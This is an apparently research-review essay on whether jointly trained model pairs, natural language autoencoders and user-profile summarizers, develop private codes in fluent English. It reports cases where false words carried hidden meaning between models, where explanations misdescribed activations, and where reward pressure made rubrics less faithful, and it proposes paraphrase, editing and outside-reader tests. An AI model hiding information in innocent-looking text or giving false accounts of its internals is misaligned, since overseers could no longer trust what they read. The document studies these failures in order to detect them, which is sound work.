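The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, which was not trained to read an activation in place of a word, so it would at first write nonsense. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with supervised training, which they call a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then read each shortened passage and described the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict what came next.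 The verbalizer learned to write this description from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the description.

The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Claude's style of short paragraphs and bold topic headings remains after joint training.

A KL penalty also discourages the verbalizer from changing its writing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that the penalty compares the verbalizer with its own state after the warm start. The penalty therefore keeps the verbalizer close to Claude's way of writing descriptions, including any mistakes it learned from them.

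Before Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the warm start, some of their runs degenerated into garbled text while FVE kept rising. Both models were copies of a model that knew English well, so knowing English was not enough to keep their messages readable. But the verbalizer was already writing nonsense when those runs began, which gave the reconstructor little sensible English to learn from. A PLUS summarizer reads ordinary text and writes ordinary prose from the start, so it is less likely to collapse this way.

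The warm start also trains the reconstructor on conventional descriptions before joint training begins, but PLUS has no such stage for its reward model.

### What happens when someone rewrites the explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code by rewriting the explanations and giving the new versions to the reconstructor. If the two models had encoded information in the choice of synonyms or the order of the points, a rewrite that kept only the meaning should destroy it.

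Paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French, and shuffling their bullet points each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or cutting the explanation to two or three sentences lowered FVE more, but these rewrites removed content as well as changing the wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of a hidden code in their NLAs.

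*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports scores for a similar test on a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A reconstruction scores 0 if it matches its activation no better than chance, and 1 if it is perfect.

| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Function words, such as "the", masked | 0.72 | 85% |
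| Words shuffled | 0.32 | 37% |
| Content words masked | 0.04 | 4% |

Almost all the information depends on the content words. Most of it survives paraphrasing, though the score fell by 11%. Some of that loss may come from content the paraphrase dropped, and some may come from dependence on the original wording.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a smaller effect in one released NLA, using a different scale on which replacing an explanation with one written for another activation counts as a 100% loss. When an uninvolved model rewrote the explanations, the loss was 2.1%. Denamganaï concludes that private conventions do not explain the NLA's failures.

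These tests can detect a code that depends on the form of the text, such as the choice between "brief" and "concise". They are much worse at detecting words whose meanings have shifted. Suppose an NLA has swapped cats and dogs, so that the verbalizer writes "a passage about dogs" for a text about cats. If this is paraphrased as "this text concerns dogs", the reconstructor would still rebuild the activation for cats. Surviving a paraphrase shows that the information lies in what the words mean, but the words may still be false, and the reconstructor may not interpret them in the ordinary way.

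Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not seen a hidden code in their warm-started runs, but they think enough optimization pressure would probably turn plain English into one eventually.

### Explanations that work although they are false

The writing quality of the explanations did fall steadily during joint training, which did not surprise Fraser-Taliente and colleagues because nothing rewarded good writing. The verbalizers also made many false claims about the source text, at a roughly constant rate throughout training.

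Most of the false claims were related to the subject. For one passage about Korean historical records, the explanation named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a work that does not appear in the passage. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names, quotations and other details.

A false detail can still help the reconstructor. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, still indicates that the text concerns Korean history. A person who knows the subject would infer this too, so this is mostly inaccuracy rather than a private code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims, removing true ones harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing related false claims harmed it more than removing unrelated ones. Both patterns were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

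Dingeto replaced specific claims in the Qwen explanations with false alternatives, one at a time. Of 1,517 claims, only about 2% clearly affected the reconstruction when changed. The test misses many real effects, so the true share is probably higher, but the reconstructor seems to depend mainly on the gist of the explanation.

Denamganaï found a similar gap, using the NLA's own reconstructor to score explanations. It scored the explanation written for an activation above explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, the original scored higher only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with 35 cases the standard error was 6.7 points, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. The test also assumes that the original explanation was true, which NLA explanations often are not.

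Šekrst and Geld make the general point that identifying something is different from describing it. A nickname can pick one person out of a crowd even if it describes them wrongly. Reconstruction likewise requires only that the text narrow down which activation it came from.

One experiment also suggests that the reconstructor takes some words in their ordinary sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a carrot, and the NLA's explanation suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They edited the explanation to mention a mouse, a house and cheese instead. They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. At a high enough strength, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and ended the line with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts.

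This is like a user editing a profile and getting the change she asked for. So some edits to an explanation can have sensible effects even when many of its details are false.

### A private code in invented stories

Dingeto also tested NLAs on invented stories, where every claim can be checked exactly. Small models learned to predict 120,000 stories built from templates. In one version, each story gave a person's name, a place and an object, and later an activity and an ending. Dingeto recorded the activation before the activity appeared, so it could not contain the activity or the ending.

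In one of these stories, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer instead described "Mia at the market carrying a mirror" and said that she went on to paint. The reconstruction nevertheless scored 0.94. Dingeto then changed one word at a time:

| Word in the explanation | True of the story? | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| market | No | 0.10 |
| mirror | No | 0.11 |
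| paint | No | 0.14 |
| shell (the ending) | No | 0.00 |

The reconstructor hardly used the correct name, but it depended on three false words. The activation contained nothing about painting, so "paint" could not have been even a poor description of it, and the two models were using the word to send other information.

To check whether these meanings were private, Dingeto tested a second reconstructor that had never seen the pair's explanations. Changing the words in these slots affected the result 53% to 89% of the time with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% of the time with the new one. True claims kept their effect. If the new reconstructor were simply worse at the task, true claims should have lost their effect too.

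Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training, even though the pairs had begun with supervised training on correct descriptions. Each sentence was still perfectly readable. These runs are the clearest evidence that joint training can give ordinary words a private meaning in fluent text.

The models were very small, though, and had been trained only on these stories. "Market" had few other uses that could have kept its meaning stable. On the Qwen NLA, Dingeto found that explanations relied on gist rather than private codes of this kind.

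The codes disappeared in all five runs when Dingeto changed the story model's training so that its activations kept selected facts in an easily readable form. New verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time. This fits Sullivan and Koller's suggestion that drift is more likely when training does not start near a good solution. A user's history often contains fairly plain evidence of their tastes, which should make honest profiles easier to learn, but nobody has tested this directly.

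### Starting with false descriptions

Another group of researchers used Anthropic's released code to test how much the warm start matters. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, using 20,000 documents where Anthropic had used 100,000, and varied only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start.

In one run, every description ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to all its explanations, but joint training removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. In another run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions, using devices such as comparisons with its merchants. Carthage appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 steps of joint training and in 0.6% after 200.

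The researchers think the 150-token limit explains this. A sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information, and it takes up space that the verbalizer could use for something informative. Joint training can therefore remove unwanted material from a text if that material is useless to the model reading it.

The researchers also told Claude to write claims that were related to the passage but untrue, and trained a pair of models from those descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged the claims in the explanations of 1,000 new passages, giving partial credit to partly correct ones. The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the source text, because nobody knows what is true of the model's internal processing.

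| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor's FVE on Claude's descriptions, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Pair's FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false start lowered the final FVE by only 0.02, yet more than 99% of that pair's claims were still implausible. Joint training made the false-start pair very slightly more truthful and the normal pair much less truthful. In the larger models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, the rate of false claims stayed flat.

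The KL penalty may have made the false start harder to correct, because it penalizes the verbalizer for leaving its warm-started style whether or not the descriptions in that style are true.

The researchers offer two explanations for how false text could carry so much information. One is that most of the information is in a few true words. Even when told to make everything false, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the passage correctly. For a textile workshop's advertisement, it invented a Portuguese origin for the craft but correctly gave the final word as "wheat". In an earlier experiment on an NLA for Gemma 3 12B, deleting the last paragraph of an explanation, which describes the final token, did far more damage than deleting the others. The researchers also trained a pair using only Claude's last paragraphs, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

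Alternatively, the false claims may follow a pattern. If Claude invents one kind of falsehood for recipes and another for legal documents, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the falsehood. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning. The pattern could be partly visible to an outside reader, for instance when a false claim fits the right theme, or it could be a private code.

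The result for last paragraphs suggests that the first explanation could account for most of the score, but it does not rule out the second. Giving the false explanations to the normally trained reconstructor would help distinguish the two possibilities. It should reconstruct the activations well if the score comes from a correctly quoted last word, and badly if the score comes from a pattern that only the other pair had learned.

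The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a small set of documents. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate. Its claims were plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Its reconstruction score (FVE) was 0.61, lower than those of the Qwen pairs, so a higher score does not indicate more truthful explanations when comparing different models.

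### Chalnev's version and later experiments

Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Chalnev calls it cycle consistency, because turning an activation into text and back should roughly recover the original activation. Chalnev trained the pair of models on activations from the middle of Qwen3-8B. The warm start used about 50,000 examples, in which the writer answered questions about activations or predicted nearby words. Joint training then ran for 4,000 steps, with a KL penalty for diverging from the original model.

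When the reader turned a description back into an activation, the closest match among 1,000 candidates was the right one 95.7% of the time. But the descriptions often got details wrong. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the writer described a girl named Sarah giving away marbles.

The writer also left out facts that the activation contained. For sums with two-digit answers, its descriptions never gave the exact answer and included the correct first digit only about half the time, although a linear classifier could read that digit from the activation every time. Chalnev warns that the writer only needs to put the reader into a similar internal state, and that this is especially easy when both come from the same model. The writer might do this by guessing the original text instead of describing the activation.

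Other experiments confirm that quite different texts can work about equally well for rebuilding activations. In one quick test on Qwen, the warm start taught the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the passage instead of describing it. The verbalizer did this badly, and the pair's FVE was only 0.19 before joint training. Joint training raised it to 0.67, about the same as with a normal start, and the resulting explanations read like loose imitations of the source.

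NLA explanations also contain a lot of text that adds little to reconstruction. When a researcher penalized a Qwen3-8B verbalizer slightly for each token, the explanations became 28% shorter with almost no change in FVE. A penalty twice as large shortened them by about 40% and reduced FVE by 0.015. The reconstructor was accidentally frozen during these runs, but the researcher found similar results at two settings after fixing the mistake. Shorter explanations might contain fewer spurious claims, though under heavy penalties the verbalizer did little more than repeat the last few words of the source.

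A more direct approach is to reward factual accuracy. A researcher added such a reward in an experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B, using exact string matches to check the explanations. The explanations became more truthful and still kept the information needed for reconstruction. Exact matching is a crude check that suits names better than opinions, but the result suggests that the false names were not essential for reconstruction.

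### How user profiles differ

A profile needs to carry much less information than an NLA explanation. Picking one activation out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, and rebuilding its numbers takes far more, whereas a profile on P-2 needs only one bit. Training therefore puts less pressure on the summarizer to abandon ordinary English.

A small message is also easier to hide. The false-start experiment suggests that a reader can do well using only a small part of a text. A reward model could likewise make good predictions from one phrase in a profile, even if the other sentences were empty or wrong.

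PLUS also has noisier rewards. An NLA compares the reconstruction with a whole activation, which measures in detail how well the explanation worked. A PLUS summarizer gets its reward from one choice between two answers. Someone who usually puts honesty first may pick the more helpful answer this time, so an accurate profile can earn a bad reward. This noise should make it harder for the summarizer and reward model to learn a weak private association, especially on a dataset such as PRISM, where even good profiles barely improve the predictions. It also makes training less reliable at removing false statements.

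The largest difference is that users know a lot about their own tastes. Researchers can check an NLA's claims about a passage against the passage itself, but they have no similar way to check its claims about a model's reasoning. A user would notice at once if a profile were as inaccurate as most of these explanations, but would be much less likely to object to a true sentence with a private meaning, such as "asks practical questions".

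## Tests of whether a profile means what it says

A profile may be unreadable or false, or the reward model may use its words in a sense no one else would. Different tests catch these failures. Researchers have run several of the easier tests on profile systems, but often on profiles that joint training had barely changed, or that came from a summarizer whose reward model was frozen.

### Checks on the words themselves

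The simplest test is to check whether the text consists of ordinary words. *POPI* reports such a check on ELIX, a dataset of explanations for five educational levels. A list of the 50,000 most frequent English words covered 99.8% of the words in the trained summaries. The same list covers 98.8% of the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American prose, so the summaries' vocabulary was, if anything, plainer than that of published writing. *POPI* also reports no clumps of symbols, no words of three or more letters without a vowel, and no letters repeated three times in a row.

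This test rules out little more than the crudest kind of private code. A summarizer that swapped "cats" and "dogs" would get a perfect score. So would one that wrote "short code code code", because each word is common. A fluency score from a separate language model would detect the repetition but not the swap.

Training also shortened the ELIX summaries from an average of 536 tokens to 53. To check whether brevity alone explained the improvement, the researchers told the untrained model to write short summaries, which averaged 79 tokens. GPT-4o judged answers written with each kind of summary against answers written without one. Answers written with the untrained model's summaries won 47% of the time at either length, and those written with the trained model's summaries won 64%. Training had therefore changed something other than length, but this comparison can't distinguish a private code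 from a good description, because either could raise the win rate.

A profile can be fluent and still fail to describe its user. One simulated user in the Roleplay dataset, where each has a detailed personality, is a 50-year-old Romanian civil engineer who cares about sustainability. The trained summarizer's profile of him begins "I can answer questions and provide information on a wide range of topics", which describes an assistant rather than the engineer. *POPI* attributes this to the KL penalty, which pulls the summarizer back towards the original model's behaviour when the rewards give it little guidance.

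### PLUS summaries in the hands of GPT-4

A more informative test is to give the profile to a competent model that was not used in the training. Nam and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on PRISM, the dataset of real people's conversations. They gave each model a question and two answers and had it predict which answer the user had preferred, once with the PLUS summary and once without it. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

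| Choices | Number | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with summary | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known users, questions about values | 277 | 65.7 | 77.25 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
| Known users, controversial questions | 307 | 52.2 | 73.0 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| New users | 308 | 65.9 | 72.1 | 74.35 | 74.35 |

GPT-4o improved in every row, by as much as 21 points. GPT-4.1 gained about three points on each kind of question from known users. That is roughly nine or ten extra correct choices, which could be chance. It gained nothing for new users.

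GPT-4o's improvement suggests that the summaries contain something an outside model can use, but it may not be information about the individual. Many of the PRISM summaries that Nam and colleagues print describe a preference for detailed or balanced answers, which most people may share. GPT-4.1 without a summary did about as well as GPT-4o with one, except on controversial questions, where it was about four points behind. Perhaps the summaries mainly helped GPT-4o predict what people in general prefer, which GPT-4.1 could already do without them. Giving each model a different user's summary would test this. If accuracy stayed the same, the summaries would not be personal. Nam and colleagues do not report that comparison.

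GPT-4o was also not given the summaries from the untrained summarizer. The table compares a PLUS summary with no summary, so the benefit could have been there before any joint training.

Still, the results on PRISM are not what an important private code would produce. The jointly trained reader should then gain more from a profile than an outsider does. For known users, the PLUS reward model scored only about three points more than an ordinary reward model with no user information, a much smaller gain than GPT-4o's. For new users, it did worse:

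| Reward model | Accuracy on new PRISM users |
|---|---|
| No user information (BTL) | 62.9% |
| No user information, spread of scores (DPL) | 65.3% |
| Untrained summaries | 62.3% |
| PLUS summaries | 59.7% |
| Users' own ratings of what matters to them | 62.3% |

Nam and colleagues explain that the models without user information do well here by predicting what the majority would choose. The PLUS reward model is far smaller than GPT-4o, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that the reward model got useful information that GPT-4o missed.

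PLUS tested outside readers only on PRISM. Joint training improved accuracy there by 1.6 points over untrained summaries, compared with 9.5 points on P-2, the UltraFeedback dataset with two kinds of simulated user. Even if a private code explained the whole gain on PRISM, its effect would be only 1.6 points, too small for this test to detect. The large gain that needs explaining is on P-2, and no published PLUS result tests outside readers on those summaries.

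GPT-4o would be a suitable reader for that test because the dataset was built from GPT-4's ratings of honesty and helpfulness. If the trained summaries helped GPT-4o nearly as much as a plain sentence naming the user's priority, most of the gain on P-2 would come from meaning that an outside reader can understand. If they helped it no more than the untrained summaries did, a private code would become a serious possibility.

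Nam and colleagues also had the GPT-4 models write answers for new PRISM users. A reward model given the users' own ratings gave the higher score to the answers written with PLUS summaries 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for GPT-4.1. But for new users, this reward model predicted people's real choices only 62.3% of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary reward model that had no information about them. It may have been rewarding qualities that most users like rather than each user's own preferences.

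The printed answers do show GPT-4 following the summaries' ordinary English meaning. When one summary included a preference for practical suggestions over lengthy explanations, the answer shrank from 166 words to 56. This doesn't show that the reward model interprets the summaries the same way.

### POPI summaries in eight other models

*POPI* tested its summaries more widely, on eight models that took no part in the training: DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o mini, two Mistral models and three sizes of Llama. GPT-4o was given each user's true personality and compared the answer each model produced with information about the user to the answer it produced without it. A score of 50% means that the information made no difference on average.

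| Information given to the model | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw examples of the user's choices | 63.1% | 62.9% | 43.0% |
| Untrained summary | 55.8% | 54.3% | 47.6% |
| Trained summary | 70.8% | 79.9% | 52.6% |

In the Review dataset, users differ in whether they like positive or negative reviews and in how long they want them to be. All eight models did best with the trained summaries on this dataset. On ELIX, the trained summaries were best on average, but DeepSeek-R1 did better with the raw examples.

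The Roleplay results are mixed. Mistral Small won 69% of comparisons with untrained summaries but only 48% with trained ones. Claude won 38% with trained summaries, worse than with no information. The researchers point out that eight examples per user reveal little about a complicated personality, which fits the engineer's empty profile.

The good results on ELIX and Review show that reinforcement learning can produce profiles other models can use. But the summarizer's reader was frozen, so these results are not evidence about joint training.

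The variant that trained the summarizer and the generator in alternation is more relevant. The outside reader is the original generator, which had not adapted to this variant's summaries. "Accuracy" below is how often a summary moved the generator's probabilities towards the preferred answer, and the win rate is again measured against answers written with no summary.

| | Generator frozen while the summarizer learned | Both trained in alternation |
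|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trained generator | 80.2% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy, original generator | 69.4% | 57.8% |
| Win rate, trained generator | 58.1% | 54.6% |
| Win rate, original generator | 52.5% | 17.0% |

The trained generators did about equally well, but the original generator gained much less from the alternating summaries than from the others. Its accuracy gain over the 50% baseline was about a quarter of the trained generator's with the alternating summaries and nearly two-thirds with the others.

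This is the most suspicious result from a profile system. A private code would produce exactly this pattern, but so could the great length of the alternating summaries. Reading a few dozen of the summaries, or giving the original generator shortened versions, would help a lot in deciding between the two explanations.

### Choosing an outside reader

A new reward model trained from scratch on the finished profiles would learn any private code they contain, so it can't serve as an independent check. Suppose the summarizer writes "concise" for users who put honesty first and "brief" for everyone else. The new model's training data would pair profiles containing those words with the choices of the users they describe. After a hundred examples of each, it would almost certainly learn that "concise" goes with honest answers. A chat model could pick up the same pattern from a few dozen solved cases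 in its prompt. An outside reader therefore has to interpret the profiles without having seen any paired with choices.

A reader that meets this condition may still be too weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 test cases, each with one answer that suits a particular user's wishes and one that neglects them. Human raters found both kinds of answer accurate and helpful, but gave the suitable ones nearly 5 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes and the others about 1.5. Ordinary reward models were less accurate with up to ten items from the user's history in their prompts than with none.

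People had written the questions and explanations in those histories, so a private code cannot explain the drop in accuracy. The reward models had been trained only on questions and answers, and they handled the extra text poorly. When Ma and colleagues had another model first turn the history into explicit criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above the original level. Anyone who tested a PLUS profile on such a reward model and saw accuracy fall could easily mistake the reward model's weakness for a private code in the profile.

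The near-chance scores of the static reward models in PLUS invite the same mistake.

Testing with a strong reader can also mislead. Summaries of new PRISM users did not improve GPT-4.1's predictions, perhaps because it already predicted those users' choices well from the answers alone.

A plain sentence about the user's true preference makes a good control. On P-2, one could give the outside reader "This user puts honesty first" and measure how much its accuracy rises. If accuracy rises ten points with that sentence but only one with the trained profile, the reader can use a plain description, and the profile is not conveying the preference to it. A reader that gains only one point from each is unsuitable for the test.

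### What people can learn from a profile

Gao and colleagues explicitly worried that LangPTune's jointly trained writer might produce a "secret code" that only the recommender could understand. They therefore tested its profiles on 150 paid online workers and on GPT-4. Each question showed a profile and two films, one that the user really watched next and one picked at random. The workers saw three kinds of text, for 450 answers on each:

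| Text shown | People correct | GPT-4 correct | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw list of films, descriptions and reviews | 57.1% | 75.6% | 465 words |
| Profile before training | 54.7% | 73.3% | 292 words |
| Profile after joint training | 58.9% | 76.7% | 256 words |

People and GPT-4 both did slightly better with the trained profiles than with the untrained ones, so joint training had not made the profiles obviously less useful to outsiders. The 4.2-point gain for people was not statistically significant ($p = 0.201$). Gao and colleagues note that the untrained profiles more often had missing line breaks and stray spaces, which could account for much of the difference.

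The workers scored well below GPT-4 with every kind of text, and Gao and colleagues suspect that some guessed at random to finish sooner. Guessing pulls all three scores towards 50% and makes any real difference between them harder to see.

More importantly, the study doesn't compare people with the recommender that trained alongside the writer. That recommender ranks more than 10,000 films, so its published scores can't be compared with accuracy at choosing between two. Giving it the same two-film questions would be easy, and would show whether it had learned to get more from the trained profiles than GPT-4 could. Without that comparison, the study shows that the profiles kept the information other readers can use, but not how much they gained that only the recommender can use.

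People can also check a profile against the history it summarizes. One LangPTune user gave *Life of Pi* three stars out of five, praising its story, visuals and message but finding parts of it potentially boring. According to the trained profile, this user particularly liked the film's "unexpected connections and surprises". The review mentions neither, but the shop's description of the film refers to an "unexpected connection" between a boy and a tiger.

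This claim looks useful to the recommender whether or not it is true. LangPTune's recommender compares a profile's text with film descriptions, so borrowing phrases from those descriptions might improve the match. One example isn't enough to establish that, and the untrained model may have made similar mistakes. Still, only someone who had read the review would notice the problem.

The published PLUS summaries are also readable, with occasional oddities. A summary from Pets correctly describes an interest in cats, but then excludes topics related to "human effects", a phrase whose meaning is unclear. In a PRISM summary, the user's preferences "lean towards a balanced response between detail and brevity", but the next sentence describes what "the assistant prefers". In another summary, the user wants detailed explanations and values conciseness once they have been given.

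Users would probably accept such sentences because they are hard to disagree with. But vague sentences are also easier than specific ones to give a private meaning. If the reward model treated "a balanced response between detail and brevity" as a sign that someone dislikes jokes, nobody could tell from reading the phrase.

### Rewriting the profile

To test whether the exact wording matters, an uninvolved model can reword each profile without changing its meaning. The original reward model then makes its predictions from the new version. Its accuracy should fall if the reward model had relied on the choice between "brief" and "concise", or on whether a profile opens with "This user" or "The user".

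The loss is easier to interpret as a fraction of what the profile had contributed. Let $A_{\text{profile}}$ be the accuracy with the original profile, $A_{\text{paraphrase}}$ the accuracy with a faithful paraphrase, and $A_{\text{none}}$ the accuracy without a profile. The private share of the gain is

$$\text{private share} = \frac{A_{\text{profile}} - A_{\text{paraphrase}}}{A_{\text{profile}} - A_{\text{none}}}.$$

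Here are three invented systems with the same accuracy:

| Invented system | No profile | Original profile | Paraphrase | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 69% | 68% | 9% |
| B | 58% | 69% | 64% | 45% |
| C | 58% | 69% | 58% | 100% |

An ordinary accuracy table would not distinguish these systems. But if a user honestly rewrote her profile in her own words, she would keep almost all of its benefit in system A and lose all of it in system C.

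The no-profile baseline should come from a reward model trained without profiles. The jointly trained model has never worked without a profile, so it might do unusually badly if given a blank one. That would inflate the profile's apparent gain and make the private share look too small.

Paraphrasing can also reduce accuracy when there is no code. The rewriting model may weaken "insists on" to "likes", or the reward model may respond badly to any unfamiliar style. Human readers can check a sample for lost meaning. To measure the effect of style, researchers could train another reward model on varied, plain descriptions of the users' true preferences, then paraphrase the descriptions. If paraphrasing lowered this model's accuracy by one point, only four of the five points lost in system B would need another explanation, and its private share would fall to 36%.

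The measure is practical only where profiles improve accuracy substantially. The P-2 test has about 2,000 choices. If paraphrasing changed whether the prediction was right in 10% of them, the standard error of the accuracy loss would be about 0.7 points. Profiles raise accuracy by 11 points on this test, so the standard error of the private share would be about 6 percentage points. The PRISM test has about 1,000 choices and a gain of roughly three points. Under the same assumption, its standard error would be more than 30 percentage points, so the result would mean very little.

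A low private share also doesn't rule out private meanings. If two models had swapped the meanings of "cats" and "dogs", their private share would be zero, because a paraphrase would keep the wrong animal. Similarly, a private meaning attached to "asks practical questions" might survive when the phrase is reworded as "tends to ask hands-on questions". The measure covers only information that depends on wording, so it gives at best a minimum for the private information in a profile.

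Nam and colleagues do not report a paraphrase test, although it would need no new training. *POPI* changed the instructions surrounding its summaries but not the summaries themselves, and the average win rate on ELIX across the eight outside models rose only from 70.8% to 71.9%. Paraphrasing did only modest damage in natural language autoencoders, which is mildly encouraging for PLUS because the systems are similar.

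### Editing one claim

In an editing test, unlike a paraphrasing test, the tester changes the meaning of one claim, leaves the rest of the profile alone, and checks whether the reward model's scores change as a reader would expect. This test comes closest to checking what users want from a readable profile.

Take this invented profile of Dana:

> This user likes short answers with working code and asks practical questions.

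The test uses a question with two correct answers, one short and one long. Before seeing any scores, several people predict how each edit should affect the short answer's lead. The table shows invented results for three reward models, all of which start with the short answer ahead by 1.5 points.

| Edit | Change people expect | Ordinary reading | Private meaning in "practical questions" | Signal in the opening words |
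|---|---|---|---|---|
| "short" becomes "long" | Large fall | −2.7 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Delete "asks practical questions" | Little or none | −0.1 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| "This user" becomes "The user" | None | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.4 |

The second reward model barely responds when the user changes the relevant claim, because it gets her taste for short answers from somewhere else. The third responds correctly to that edit, so a test that used only that edit would miss its private signal, which appears only when someone changes words that should not matter. A thorough test therefore has to include both kinds of edit. It should also use many questions, since a hidden signal about age may affect answers about music but not answers about code.

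A swapped code fails this test even if it did well on the paraphrase test, because changing "dogs" to "cats" would make the reward model favour dogs.

Passing this test would show that a user can steer the reward model with ordinary English, but the original profile could still be false, because a reward model can respond sensibly to edits of a false description.

Nam and colleagues suggest inviting users to edit their summaries but do not test the effects of those edits. Gao and colleagues leave the study of manual changes to future work. They mention research by Ramos and colleagues on how changes to a profile affect recommendations, but Ramos and colleagues did not train the profile writer jointly with the recommender.

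A reward model's predictions may not depend much on the preferences a profile states. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preferences in a user's raw history, the reward models they studied mostly kept their predictions, although a short profile may affect predictions more than a long history does.

### Accuracy and faithfulness can move apart

All the tests so far measure how the text affects a reader. A fidelity test compares the text with an independent account of what it should contain. In October 2026, Liu and Wang ran one on a system that writes criteria for grading answers (*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*). They found that reinforcement learning made the criteria less faithful while average accuracy rose slightly.

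The ReVeR system has a writer that reads a request and lists criteria for a good answer, and a judge that scores each answer against the list. Some criteria are hard rules, such as a word limit, which an answer meets or fails. Others are principles, such as clarity, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. The writer first learned from examples written by a stronger model. It was then trained by reinforcement learning while the judge stayed frozen. The writer earned a reward of 1 when its criteria led the judge to score the preferred answer higher, and 0 when the answers tied or the preferred one scored lower.

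For the fidelity test, Liu and Wang used lists of criteria that experts had written from the request alone. They used another model to match ReVeR's criteria to the experts' by meaning. Recall is the share of the experts' criteria that ReVeR included, precision is the share of ReVeR's criteria that matched one of the experts', and F1 combines the two. All the figures are percentages.

| | Chat, before | Chat, after | Instructions, before | Instructions, after |
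|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 31.1 | 27.4 | 47.2 | 39.2 |
| Precision | 37.5 | 29.3 | 48.3 | 39.0 |
| F1 | 32.1 | 27.0 | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Hard rules among the criteria | 48.2 | 37.8 | 66.1 | 52.5 |
| Pairs that ended in a tie | 3.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Preferred answer identified | 52.7 | 52.3 | 61.0 | 62.1 |

After reinforcement learning, agreement with the experts fell on every measure, while accuracy on the same requests hardly changed. Average accuracy over all the reward-model tests rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, so accuracy alone would suggest that the criteria had improved slightly.

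The reward explains much of the change. A tie earns no reward, and a hard rule produces a tie whenever both answers obey it. A principle scored out of 100 rarely produces one, so the writer dropped explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added generic qualities such as accuracy.

Training can also reward a summarizer for leaving out of a user's profile whatever doesn't help predict the user's choices. Suppose Dana always wants answers in Spanish, and both answers in every training pair are already in Spanish. Mentioning Spanish would never improve a prediction of which answer she prefers, so training would not reward the summarizer for using any of its fifty words on what may be her most important requirement.

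This shows that freezing the reader, here the judge, doesn't keep the text faithful. The new criteria are not a private code, though, because the judge was frozen and a stranger could easily understand them.

The study also includes Rubric-ARM, whose criteria writer and judge do train in alternation. Its F1 was 23.6% on chat and 34.9% on instructions. Rubric-RM, an earlier system that learned from examples, scored slightly lower, at 22.8% and 32.2%. So there is no sign here that joint training pulled the criteria away from what experts would write, though the two systems differ in other ways.

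A reader can misapply even faithful text. One request required the letter "p" at least 15 times, and Rubric-ARM's writer correctly listed that rule. One answer had 16 and the other had 13. The judge chose the one with 13 in all six comparisons, and in one of them its output stated that only this answer met the rule. This is probably because the judge can't count letters reliably, since ReVeR's judge, which counted with a short program, chose correctly every time. But the outputs of a reader that can't follow a plain sentence can look much like those of a reader that gives it a private meaning.

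For profiles, the independent account could come from the users. Before their conversations began, PRISM participants rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. Nam and colleagues print three users' ratings beside the summaries of those users but do not measure how well the two agree. The check is even simpler on P-2, because every simulated user's true preference is known. In an afternoon, someone with the trained summarizer could count how many summaries for honesty-first users mention honesty or anything close to it.
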